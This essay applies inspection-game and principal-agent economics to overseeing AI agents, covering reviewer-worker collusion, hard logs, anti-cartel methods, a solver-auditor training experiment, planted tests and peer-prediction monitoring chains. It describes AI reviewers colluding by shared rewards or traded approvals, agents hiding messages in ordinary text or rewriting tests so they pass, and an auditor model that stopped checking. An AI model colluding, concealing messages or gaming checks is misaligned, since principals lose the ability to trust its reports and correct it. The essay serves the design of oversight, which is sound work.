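If different companies run the worker and the supervisor, the bribe can be money, such as a rebate from one company to the other. If one company runs both, no money changes hands, but three other things could make a favourable report worthwhile for the supervisor.

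A shared reward is one way a reviewer can come to collude with a worker, even without a side deal. Suppose training scores both agents on whether a user accepts their joint answer. A lenient review then raises both scores whenever the user misses the fault. The recursive agents in Gandhi and colleagues' work sometimes received a bonus for the share of their sub-agents that succeeded. If such an agent also judged that success, it could earn the bonus by passing everything. Tirole's flat wage suggests making the reviewer's reward independent of its verdict, but the reviewer would then have no reason to look closely.

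Agents that take turns reviewing each other's work may also collude by trading approvals. People sustain such arrangements by remembering past favours, but an agent that starts each task with a fresh context window cannot do so unless it leaves itself a note, for instance in a shared file. Training could still produce the habit. If copies of a model review each other and a copy's score rises when another approves its work, training rewards lenient reviewing across the whole group.

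Even without a bribe, a reviewer built on the same model as the worker may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. The standard remedy, a larger reward for finding faults, won't help the reviewer find a fault it cannot recognize. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a related risk, that agents tuned from one underlying model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating. The paper therefore recommends mixing models from different developers.

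Tests of AI collusion provide little evidence of how often agents collude unprompted. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that every colluding agent in existing test sets was instructed to collude, so a detector could score well just by spotting the instructions.

### Which logs are hard evidence

Idowu and colleagues recommend that systems record three things from the start: messages between agents, with times and routing; actions such as bids, payments and tool calls; and everything that agents read from or write to shared memory. These records are hard evidence as long as the agents cannot edit them. If the surrounding software also sends them straight to the principal, the agents cannot hide entries either, and she no longer depends on the supervisor to report those facts honestly.

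The mine example suggests that a log proving that work was done is especially valuable. If the developer accepts a security check only with the test runner's own record of all four hundred tests, a sub-agent that ran only forty cannot produce that record, and a colluding reviewer cannot help it pass. A log of forbidden actions is less reliable because the sub-agent and the reviewer would both want to leave it out of a report.

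Even a hard log proves only what it records. If the sub-agent can rewrite the tests so that they always pass, a genuine record of four hundred passes is weak evidence of good work, and the principal also needs a record of changes to the tests. Similarly, a complete message log proves which words one agent sent another, but language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) compares what a language model in the role of manager writes, which is soft information, with the capital it moves for another agent, which is a recorded fact.

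### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

People have long experience preventing collusion, especially between firms that fix prices or rig bids. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods into five groups and propose an AI version of each.

| Human institution | Proposed version for AI agents | Difficulty they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, such as fines and bans | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | An operator can relaunch a banned agent as a slightly changed version |
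| Leniency and rewards for whistleblowers | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for others | An agent may not know that it is colluding, and false reports may pay |
| Monitoring and audits | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Similar behaviour may come from similar training |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | Less free communication, a mix of models | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
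| Governance, such as staff rotation and signed declarations | Rotating models, separating overseers from operators | Agents may adapt faster than the rules |

They describe their work as mainly conceptual and do not test the proposals. Much of the evidence they cite concerns rival sellers. In one simulation by Chica and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high, and a penalty for pricing above the market average removed nearly all the collusion. This is encouraging for markets, where an overseer can compare each price with the average. A principal who needs a supervisor usually has no such benchmark.

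Leniency is also harder to apply to automated agents than to companies. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The offer worked because MAN had a lot to lose and could not quickly become a different company. An agent that its operator can easily reset or copy has less to lose. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, much as the miner and his supervisor could plan the slacking and split the money.

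Rotation addresses Tirole's problem most directly, because it targets the relationship between the supervisor and the worker. A new human supervisor owes the worker no favours, but a replacement AI supervisor may be another copy of the same model, with the same blind spots and learned leniency. Rotation would then remove any notes the agents had left each other, but not what they learned in training. To change that as well, the principal would have to switch to a model with a different training history.

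## An auditor that must be given a reason to check

A supervisor who takes no bribes may still fail to check the work. Checking takes time or money, and it reveals no problems if the worker is behaving well. An auditor, meaning a party that chooses whether to check a piece of work, therefore has a reason to stop checking once the work becomes reliable. The worker then has a reason to cut corners again. Economists call this an inspection game and have used it to study arms control, tax audits and crime.

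### The solver and the auditor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to a pair of language models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. A challenged answer goes to a fuller review. The game's payoffs are the rewards used in training.

The solver receives $r_A$ unless a review finds misbehaviour, in which case it receives a lower amount, $r_M$. It also gains $\Omega$ whenever it misbehaves, perhaps because earlier training on human ratings favoured confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for challenging a bad answer and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good one (a false positive). Each challenge also reduces its payoff by $r_{\text{audit}}$.

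Let $r_A = 1$, $r_M = 0$, $\Omega = 0.2$, $r_{\text{catch}} = 1$, $r_{\text{fp}} = 0.6$ and $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.2$. The payoffs are then:

| | Auditor challenges | Auditor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves | Solver 1, auditor −0.8 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | Solver 0.2, auditor 0.8 | Solver 1.2, auditor 0 |

In every cell, either the solver or the auditor would do better by switching. If the solver misbehaves and the auditor is silent, the auditor gains 0.8 by challenging. The solver then does better to behave. Once it behaves, challenging is wasteful, so the auditor goes back to being silent, and the solver gains 0.2 by misbehaving again. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each side always does the same thing.

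There is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomize. Each must be indifferent between its two options, or it would simply pick the better one. If the auditor challenges with probability $p_{\text{audit}}$, the solver gains $p_{\text{audit}}(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$ by behaving. If the solver behaves with probability $p_{\text{align}}$, the auditor gains

$$(1-p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}} - p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$$

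by challenging. Setting both gains to zero gives

$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}.$$

With the numbers above, the solver misbehaves half the time and the auditor challenges a fifth of its answers, so 40% of the time the solver misbehaves and nobody notices.

Honest mistakes can change this result. Suppose the review is always accurate, and one answer in ten is wrong even when the solver tries its best. An auditor that earns more than 7.4 per catch will then challenge every answer, and the solver will always try. This is a pure equilibrium, but the principal has to pay for a full review of every answer.

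### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the designer doubles the gap between $r_A$ and $r_M$ from 1 to 2. In the new equilibrium, the auditor challenges 10% of answers instead of 20%, and the solver still misbehaves half the time. Unnoticed misbehaviour rises from 40% of answers to 45%.

The heavier penalty at first makes the solver behave better, because it has more to lose. But the auditor then loses money on its challenges and makes fewer of them, until misbehaviour is profitable again. Because the auditor's rewards haven't changed, the solver's rate of good behaviour has to return to the level that leaves the auditor indifferent between challenging and not challenging.

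This result is known as the paradox of penalties. Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime treated the chance of being caught as fixed, so heavier punishment made crime less attractive. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) argued that the police also respond to incentives, and concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, a more severe penalty has no effect on crime in equilibrium. He called the opposite view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a responsive opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather on a desert island.

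To change the solver's behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. The solver currently behaves 50% of the time. Removing the auditor's charge for false positives would raise that to 80%, while doubling its reward for a catch would raise it to 69%. In both cases the auditor would still challenge a fifth of the answers. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives affect only what the other side does. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, describes an inspection game in which rewarding the inspector leads to more crime.

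Paying an auditor for catches works particularly badly if the principal sees only the catches. Suppose a share $m$ of the work is checked and workers misbehave in a share $1-m$ of cases. Checking 20% of the work and checking 80% of it then both produce catches in 16% of cases. An auditor paid for the number of catches will check 20%, because that takes less work. The same reasoning applies to any share above half, so the principal can never get more than half the work checked. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* finds that heavier expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the principal can obtain.

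The paradox also depends on who receives the penalty. If the auditor kept what the solver loses, doubling the penalty would also double the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, and the solver would behave better. If the auditor had to pay the solver a bonus for each good answer it challenged, it would challenge less readily and the solver would behave worse. For the game in Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), *Encouraging Compliance*, standard theory likewise predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses for compliance encourage violations. In their experiment, the fines did deter violations.

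The paradox arises only if the auditor is free to choose whether to check. If the principal could commit to challenging 21% of answers whatever happened, the solver would always behave. Doubling the penalty would then let her cut the rate to 11% without loss. Such a commitment is hard to keep because the work being checked is nearly always good.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from another player, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and earned 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Some groups began with the low penalty and others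 with the high one.

The theory predicts that thieves steal half the time under either penalty, and that inspections fall from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%) under the higher one. The table shows the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Groups that began with the low penalty | Groups that began with the high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
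| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which the theory rules out. Because inspectors checked more often than predicted under the high penalty, theft was unprofitable on average and people stole less.

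Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions combined calculation with random noise. Without noise, theft and inspection rose and fell around the predicted rates. When noise had about half the weight in decisions, the simulation came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern and finds that people learn only slowly in such games, so 15 rounds may have been too few for the paradox to appear in full. A model that trains for thousands of rounds may behave more as the theory predicts than people do.

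Tsebelis's conclusion also depends on the payoffs. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

### Why the rewards keep changing

In theory, a designer could use the equilibrium formulas to get almost any behaviour she wants. For example, with a reward of 100 per catch and a penalty gap of 20, the solver behaves 99% of the time at equilibrium and the auditor challenges 1% of answers. But agents that learn by trial and error may never reach that equilibrium.

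Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model citizens and inspectors who copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in a cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. In smaller ones, chance eventually leads everyone to do the same thing. In these smaller populations, crime is more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely to die out when they are moderate.

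Their most worrying case has very few inspectors, who adapt quickly. If crime starts out rare, inspectors who don't inspect do better than those who do, so the others copy them until nobody inspects. When crime comes back, there is no active inspector left to copy, and everyone ends up a criminal however large the penalty is.

Agarwal and colleagues want the solver always to behave and the auditor never to need to challenge. This is not an equilibrium, because the solver would gain $\Omega$ by misbehaving. But models change gradually during training, so a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the models near that point. The training experiment tests this.

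### Training the pair on programming problems

Both agents started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model for programming. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the problem and the program, and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The benchmark's own tests then showed whether the program was correct.

The researchers chose values for the principal: 1 for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that nobody noticed. These values affected the agents only through a controller, which picked one of eight reward tables in each of 80 rounds. The solver and then the auditor trained on the chosen table for 75 steps each. The controller measured the principal's value on separate problems and favoured tables that had done well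 recently, while still trying the others.

One of the three main baselines trained only the solver, for the same total number of steps. The other two trained both agents with fixed reward tables. One used a table of zeros and ones, and the other used the default table on which the controller's other seven were based.

The researchers counted a wrong program as a hallucination if the solver submitted it instead of declining. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, hallucinations fell from 62% of attempts to 29% with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60% in all three baselines. The 29% rate was 52% lower than the best baseline's. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for the pair trained on zeros and ones, a reduction of 32%.

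Much of the improvement came from the solver declining problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed on 85%, about the same as the original model. But it chose well which problems to decline, since it failed on 99% of those it would otherwise have turned down. Simpler rewards did not produce this valuable selectiveness. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining turned down all 400 problems. Still, the solver with changing rewards declined so often on LiveCodeBench that it solved fewer problems than the pair trained on zeros and ones, and the principal's value was lower than with the original model.

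The run with the default table shows how oversight can collapse. By round 46, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time. The solver then had no reason to decline, because it received 0.1 whether it declined or gave a wrong answer that nobody caught. If the auditor had caught half the wrong answers, at a penalty of 1 each, the solver would have done better to decline whenever its chance of being right was below 38%.

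Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor stopped because correct programs had become common, but that can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's held-out attempts were still wrong at the end. The auditor's rewards suggest another cause. It earned 1 for a catch and lost 2 for an invalid test, but lost nothing for failing to flag a wrong program. If a third of its tests were invalid, writing tests would have earned it nothing overall, even if all the others had caught bugs. An auditor that rarely writes tests also has little chance to learn to write better ones.

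The experiment is also weaker evidence for *adaptive* rewards than for varied ones. The controller nearly rotated through the eight tables, using each between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Two of the tables penalized the auditor for staying silent about wrong programs, which may have been enough to keep it testing. A random rotation or a fixed average of the eight tables might have worked as well, but the baselines include neither. Each method was also trained only once. Changing the rewards half as often as in the main schedule gave better results, and changing them twice as often gave worse ones.

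### What the principal has to see

The controller in this experiment knew whether each program was correct, including those that the auditor had let through. Most principals don't have a complete set of tests. If they see only the problems that the auditor raises, and it raises none, they can't tell whether the solver made no mistakes or the auditor failed to report them.

For such cases Agarwal and colleagues propose random review, though they did not test it. A trusted judge, such as a human expert, examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random share $\rho$ of the rest. The draw takes place after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided, and neither agent sees it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both lose reward, so the auditor can't protect itself by staying silent. (A principal can also test an auditor by planting violations, as the next section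 describes.)

The principal has to correct her estimate of errors because flagged answers are always reviewed and others are only sampled. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge reviews a tenth of the other 900. If 9 of those 90 are wrong, the principal should estimate that the auditor missed 90 errors, because each reviewed answer represents ten unflagged answers. When the review rate $\rho$ is small, a few chance findings can change the estimate a lot.

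Random review also makes penalties effective again, because the principal, not the auditor, sets the minimum rate of checking. If the judge is always right and $\Omega$ is 0.2, reviewing 10% of answers deters misbehaviour on its own once the penalty gap exceeds 2. If the auditor also flags 60% of bad answers and no good ones, 64% of bad answers reach the judge, and a gap of 0.32 is enough. But if the judge makes mistakes and the auditor mostly flags good answers, honest work may be punished more often than misbehaviour, and a larger penalty then makes misbehaviour more attractive.

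So the principal needs the auditor's flags, reliable verdicts on a random sample of what it did not flag, and a draw that the agents cannot predict. She doesn't need to see the agents' reasoning or effort.

### A worker who decides whether to check an AI

In many workplaces, a person hands a task to an AI and is responsible for checking the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies when such a worker will check. The AI in their model has a fixed error rate and does not respond to incentives. The institution judges the worker by results and can't control how the worker gets them.

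In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, a difference of 14. He succeeds 75% of the time by hand, which takes effort $C$, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time and takes no effort from him. Handing over the task without checking lowers his expected payoff from the result by $14 \times 0.10 = 1.4$ but saves him $C$, so he prefers it to working by hand whenever $C$ is above 1.4. They express this threshold as 0.72 on an efficiency scale that runs from 0, where $C$ is 5, to 1, where $C$ is 0.

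He can also check the AI's output. Checking effort $s$ costs him $s$ and finds a share

$$\phi(s) = 1-\frac{1}{1+2\alpha s}$$

of the AI's errors, where $\alpha$ measures how good he is at finding them. When he finds one, he redoes the task by hand. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and redoing a task is worth $14 \times 0.75 - C$ to him. If he has already decided to use the AI, he checks only if the first bit of effort is worth its cost:

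$$2\alpha \times 0.35 \times (10.5 - C) > 1.$$

For a worker with $C = 2.5$, $\alpha$ must therefore exceed about 0.18. A more laborious task raises this threshold, because every error he finds gives him more work. The workers who stop checking are therefore those who both find the task laborious and are poor at spotting errors.

The institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. It wants the average result to be worth at least 6.4. A worker with $C = 2.5$ meets this standard by hand, but may fail it once he has the AI:

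| | Checking effort | Success rate | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | | 75% | 6.75 |
| With AI, poor checker ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 0 | 65% | 4.90 |
| With AI, fair checker ($\alpha = 0.3$) | 0.49 | 71% | 6.25 |
| With AI, good checker ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.68 | 80% | 8.48 |

All three are better off using the AI, and none of them is lazy or overconfident. The poor checker saves 2.5 in effort and loses 1.4 in expected results. The institution loses more because success is worth 26 to it.

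A better AI can make results worse. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a worker with $C = 1$ who can't spot errors at all does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, he loses only 0.7 by handing over the task, so he delegates and the task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Better checking skills can have the same effect. A worker with $C = 1.25$ does the task by hand while his $\alpha$ is below 0.25. Just above 0.25, he switches to the AI and puts 0.55 into checking, and success drops from 75% to about 71%. The switch is sudden because his payoff is proportional to how often he delegates, so he does best to delegate always or never. Huang and colleagues find that the change becomes gradual if relying more heavily on AI increasingly reduces the worker's payoff. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much over a wider range of abilities.

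Huang and colleagues show how an institution might estimate the model from records, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI's output. Reading with the AI's output took about a third less time. The AI alone got all the findings right in 14 cases. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference is too small to show that the AI did harm, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

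If the institution can observe whether the checker checks, it can reward him for checking, but the payment has to depend on hard evidence that he did. Suppose it pays half the cost of checking for the fair checker in the table. He then checks as thoroughly as he can, the success rate returns to 75%, and the institution keeps 6.56 after paying him, which meets its standard.

Paying for checks doesn't solve the problem with the poor checker, whose success rate would reach only 69% even at full effort. The institution would rather he did the task by hand. If it sees only results, it would have to raise his stake in success from 14 to about 25 to get him to do so, which would cost far more than it gained. If it could see whether he used the AI, it could tell him not to.

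## Monitors that are themselves monitored

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the benchmark's tests showed whether the auditor was right. Without such tests, a monitor's effort is as hidden as the worker's. The principal could hire a second monitor to check the first, but she couldn't see whether the second was doing its job either, so she would need a third, and so on.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed closing this chain into a circle, where B monitors A, C monitors B, and A monitors C. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that a circle encourages collusion, partly because each monitor has some indirect control over his own monitor. He also shows that an open-ended chain fails if neighbours can make side deals. In his model, each monitor investigates whether the previous one made a false accusation. A monitor who finds proof will take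 a bribe to stay silent unless the reward for reporting it is at least as large as the fine the culprit would pay. But the reward also gives him a reason to accuse without investigating. To deter that, the fine for a false accusation, multiplied by the chance that the next monitor accuses him, must be at least as large as the reward.

If an investigation has a 90% chance of catching a monitor's wrongdoing, the fine has to be 1.11 times the monitor's reward, and the next monitor's reward has to match that fine. Rewards then grow by 11% per level and reach ten times their starting value after 22 levels. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, no limited budget can keep the monitors in such a chain honest.

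Two other solutions end the regress at something the principal already knows.

### Secretly asking the worker to shirk

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes that the principal test the monitor with questions whose answers she has arranged. The 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would lead him to report one without looking, and a flat wage would give him no reason to count the money. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights, and for reporting no mismatch on the others. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

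When the monitor watches a worker instead of a till, the principal creates the mismatch by secretly telling the worker to shirk. Suppose work costs the worker 1, and checking costs the monitor 1 and reveals whether the worker worked. For each job, the principal tells the worker to work with probability 0.9 and to shirk with probability 0.1. Independently, she tells the monitor to check with probability 0.2. Neither sees the other's instruction. She pays nothing on jobs where she didn't ask for a check. On the others she pays as follows:

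| Instruction to the worker | Monitor's report | Monitor receives | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | "He worked" | 1.11 | 5 |
| Work | "He shirked" | 0 | 0 |
| Shirk | "He worked" | 0 | 0 |
| Shirk | "He shirked" | 10 | 0 |

If the worker follows his instructions, a monitor who checks always gives the report that earns a payment. The monitor then earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. Without checking, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 by always reporting "he worked" and 0.1 × 10 = 1 by always reporting "he shirked". Checking is therefore as good as guessing, and slightly higher payments make it strictly better. A worker told to work doesn't know whether the monitor will check. He earns 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average by working, which just covers his cost, and nothing by shirking, so a slightly higher payment makes working strictly better.

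The principal pays 1.3 per job on average, and a tenth of the jobs don't get done. She can reduce both figures by making planted shirking and checks rarer. If each happens 1% of the time, her average cost falls to 1.01 and one job in a hundred doesn't get done, but the largest payments rise to 100. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement. The principal can get as close as she likes to having the worker always work and the monitor never check, but she can't reach that point, because a worker who knew that nobody ever checked would shirk.

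Similar tests are common in practice. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk add pictures whose quality they already know to the work they assign. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers handed them in.

The monitor might still take shortcuts, which Rahman's general result addresses. The principal can punish any shortcut that changes the pattern of reports and ignore the rest, because they catch the worker just as well. For example, a reviewing agent that searches a log with a script instead of reading it is still monitoring if it always reaches the verdict that reading would have given. It may then find an even easier method with the same results, but if its options are finite, it will eventually run out of easier ones.

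### What the principal must be able to do

The principal has to send instructions privately and keep a record of them, because the payments depend on them. If she can't prove what she told the worker, she can ask him whether he worked and use his answer instead. She also has to commit to the payments, because once the monitor has correctly reported a planted case, she owes him 10 and would save money by denying that she planted it.

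The principal also can't be the monitor or the worker. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that the monitor should own the firm, so that he would gain from monitoring well. Rahman replies that a monitor who owned the firm would never confirm that the worker had worked, because he would have to pay the wage himself. A worker who owned the firm would have to set the monitor's tests, and could avoid paying the monitor by disobeying his own instructions. By the same reasoning, an orchestrating agent that does part of the work shouldn't set the tests for the agent that reviews it. The operator, or software the operator controls, should set them.

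Side deals are a serious weakness of Rahman's scheme. If the worker tells the monitor that he was instructed to work, the monitor can report "he worked" without checking, and the worker no longer needs to work. Each saves 1 by avoiding the effort. The principal can adjust the payments so that the worker gains nothing by giving the secret away, but the monitor could still buy it from him. Strulovici adds that the principal could herself make a corrupt deal with the worker.

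The contract also has a bad equilibrium that requires no deal between the worker and the monitor. Suppose the worker always shirks and the monitor always reports "he worked" without checking. The monitor earns 1 on average. Checking would cost him 1 and gain him nothing, because the worker shirks whatever his instruction, so seeing him shirk doesn't reveal what he was told. The worker, when told to work, collects his average of 1 without working. Neither can gain by changing his behavior alone. The principal would eventually notice that the monitor never found a planted case, but the payments don't rule this outcome out.

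Planting also wastes work. Rahman notes that the principal can avoid this by asking the worker for a harmless sign instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. This works only if the monitor can't see the sign without seeing the work. Otherwise, the monitor will learn to check the sign instead of the work.

### Paying for agreement

The principal doesn't need planted cases if agents learn related facts, because she can compare their reports. The best-known version is peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005. It rewards each report according to how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The agents' information has to be related, or a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria, and in some of the others agents earn just as much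 for reports that convey no information.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, set out to remove the bad equilibria. Imagine the components of a program arranged along a line, so that related components are close together. Each is sound or faulty, with equal chances. Along the line there are random breaks, on average $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and the condition of the components after a break is a fresh draw. Two components at distance $d$ are therefore in the same condition with probability

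$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e^{-\lambda d}.$$

The principal knows the condition of the component at position 0. Every other component has an agent, who can learn its condition at a cost of $c$. An agent who shirks makes a report unrelated to the component's condition.

Suppose an agent at distance $d$ from the principal's component receives a bonus $w$ if its report matches what she knows. If it shirks, it matches half the time. It will work if

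$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-\lambda d}\right)w - c \;\ge\; \tfrac12 w,$$

which means that $w$ must be at least $2c\,e^{\lambda d}$. Multiplying this bonus by the probability of a match gives the average payment:

$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-\lambda d}\right)\cdot 2c\,e^{\lambda d} = c\left(1+e^{\lambda d}\right).$$

Ichihashi and colleagues get the same result and show that no cheaper contract based on this comparison works regardless of what a shirker reports. The bonus has to be slightly higher to make working strictly better than shirking. Even at distance zero, the average payment is $2c$, because a shirker's guess matches half the time.

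A single bonus may have to be much larger when sound and faulty components are not equally likely. If only one component in ten is faulty, and $e^{\lambda d}=2$, an agent who always reports "sound" matches 90% of the time, while one who works matches 91%. The bonus would then have to be $100c$. The principal can instead pay $2.2c$ for agreement on "sound" and $20c$ for agreement on "faulty", which brings the average payment back to $3c$. Rahman's contract makes the same correction. In the example above, it pays nine times as much for a correct report of the rarer event.

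### A chain that starts from what the principal knows

Now suppose one agent is at distance $d$ from the principal's component and a second is at $2d$, again with $e^{\lambda d}=2$ and equal chances. If the principal compares both reports with her own knowledge, the first agent costs $c(1+2)=3c$ and the second costs $c(1+4)=5c$, for a total of $8c$. If she compares the first report with her own knowledge and the second report with the first, each comparison spans a distance of $d$, so each agent costs $3c$ and the total is $6c$.

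The saving grows quickly with more agents because the cost of a comparison rises exponentially with distance. Monitoring five agents at equal intervals would cost $67c$ directly and $15c$ in a chain.

The second agent's incentive to work depends on whether the first agent works, because if the first agent guesses, the second can match it only by luck. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore require that effort by everyone be the unique rationalizable outcome, the only one left after repeatedly removing strategies that no rational agent would use. In the chain, the first agent does best to work whatever the others do, because it has to match the principal. Knowing this, the second agent does best to work too, and the same reasoning continues down the chain, so no agent has to guess which equilibrium the others are playing. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, a chain ordered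 by distance from the principal is the cheapest arrangement for any number of agents.

The table compares four ways to pay the two agents.

| Arrangement | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal monitors both directly | $3c$ | $5c$ | $8c$ |
| Principal monitors the second agent, and both of them monitor the first | $2.25c$ | $5c$ | $7.25c$ |
| Principal monitors the first agent, who monitors the second | $3c$ | $3c$ | $6c$ |
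| As in the chain, but the second agent also monitors the first | $2.25c$ | $3c$ | $5.25c$ |

The last row shows circular peer review, which is cheaper because the principal uses more information. She pays the first agent $4c$ only if its report matches both her own knowledge and the second agent's report. A guess rarely matches both, so the average payment is lower.

But if the second agent guesses, working raises the first agent's chance of a double match only from 1/4 to 3/8. That increase is worth $0.5c$, less than the cost of the work. If the first agent guesses, the second matches it half the time whether or not the second works. So if each expects the other to shirk, both shirk, and the principal pays $3c$ on average for reports that contain no useful information. To make the first agent work even when the second guesses, she would have to raise the double-match bonus to $8c$, which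 costs $4.5c$ on average, more than the $3c$ she would pay if she ignored the second agent's report.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. An "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer, and the second model's score is how much the prediction improves. The paper proves that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. A large and diverse pool of models can approximately replace that condition. In one experiment, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

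This guarantee is weaker than the chain's. In the circular example, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to shirk, even though this leaves the first agent worse off than if both worked and the second no better off.

### Why tasks drift towards what the principal understands

So far the agents' positions have been fixed. If the principal can choose them, she learns more about the whole program by spreading the agents out, but comparisons are cheaper when the agents are close together.

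In the model, the principal must decide about every component and relies on the nearest report. Without incentive problems, she would place $n$ agents at intervals of $2/(2n+1)$ along a line of length 1. With four agents, the interval is 0.22 and the last agent is at 0.89. If $\lambda$ is 1 and effort costs 0.1, on a scale where deciding wrongly everywhere costs 1, paying for the chain shrinks the interval to about 0.16 and puts the last agent at about 0.63. When effort costs more than about 0.32, she puts every agent on the component she already understands, where they tell her nothing new.

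A developer who knows the login code would thus have agents check that code and closely related code, and leave an unfamiliar library almost unexamined. Adding agents helps because the last one works further from the login code, even though the gaps between agents shrink. Ichihashi and colleagues attribute the drift toward familiar code to the requirement that shirking never be an equilibrium. Under circular review, when effort is not very burdensome, most of the agents can even end up further from the principal than they would be without incentive problems.

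### Secret duplicate assignments

The principal can avoid most of this distortion by keeping assignments secret. Suppose she has two agents whose ideal positions are 2/5 and 4/5. With probability 9/10, she sends each agent to its ideal position and pays nothing. Otherwise, she sends both to the same position, chosen at random from the two. The agent moved from its usual position knows it has been moved, and receives a bonus for matching what the principal knows. The other agent sees only its usual assignment, and receives $40c$ for matching the moved agent's report if the two share a position.

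An agent at its usual position assigns a 5.3% probability to the other agent being there too. If both are there, working raises its chance of a match from ½ to 1, because they are looking at the same component. The expected gain from working is 0.053 × ½ × $40c$, or about $1.05c$, so the agent works every time. With $e^{\lambda d}=2$ at a distance of 2/5, the principal pays about $4.4c$ on average, compared with $6c$ for the chain. If she duplicates assignments less often, her average cost approaches $4c$ and she almost always has both agents where she wants them.

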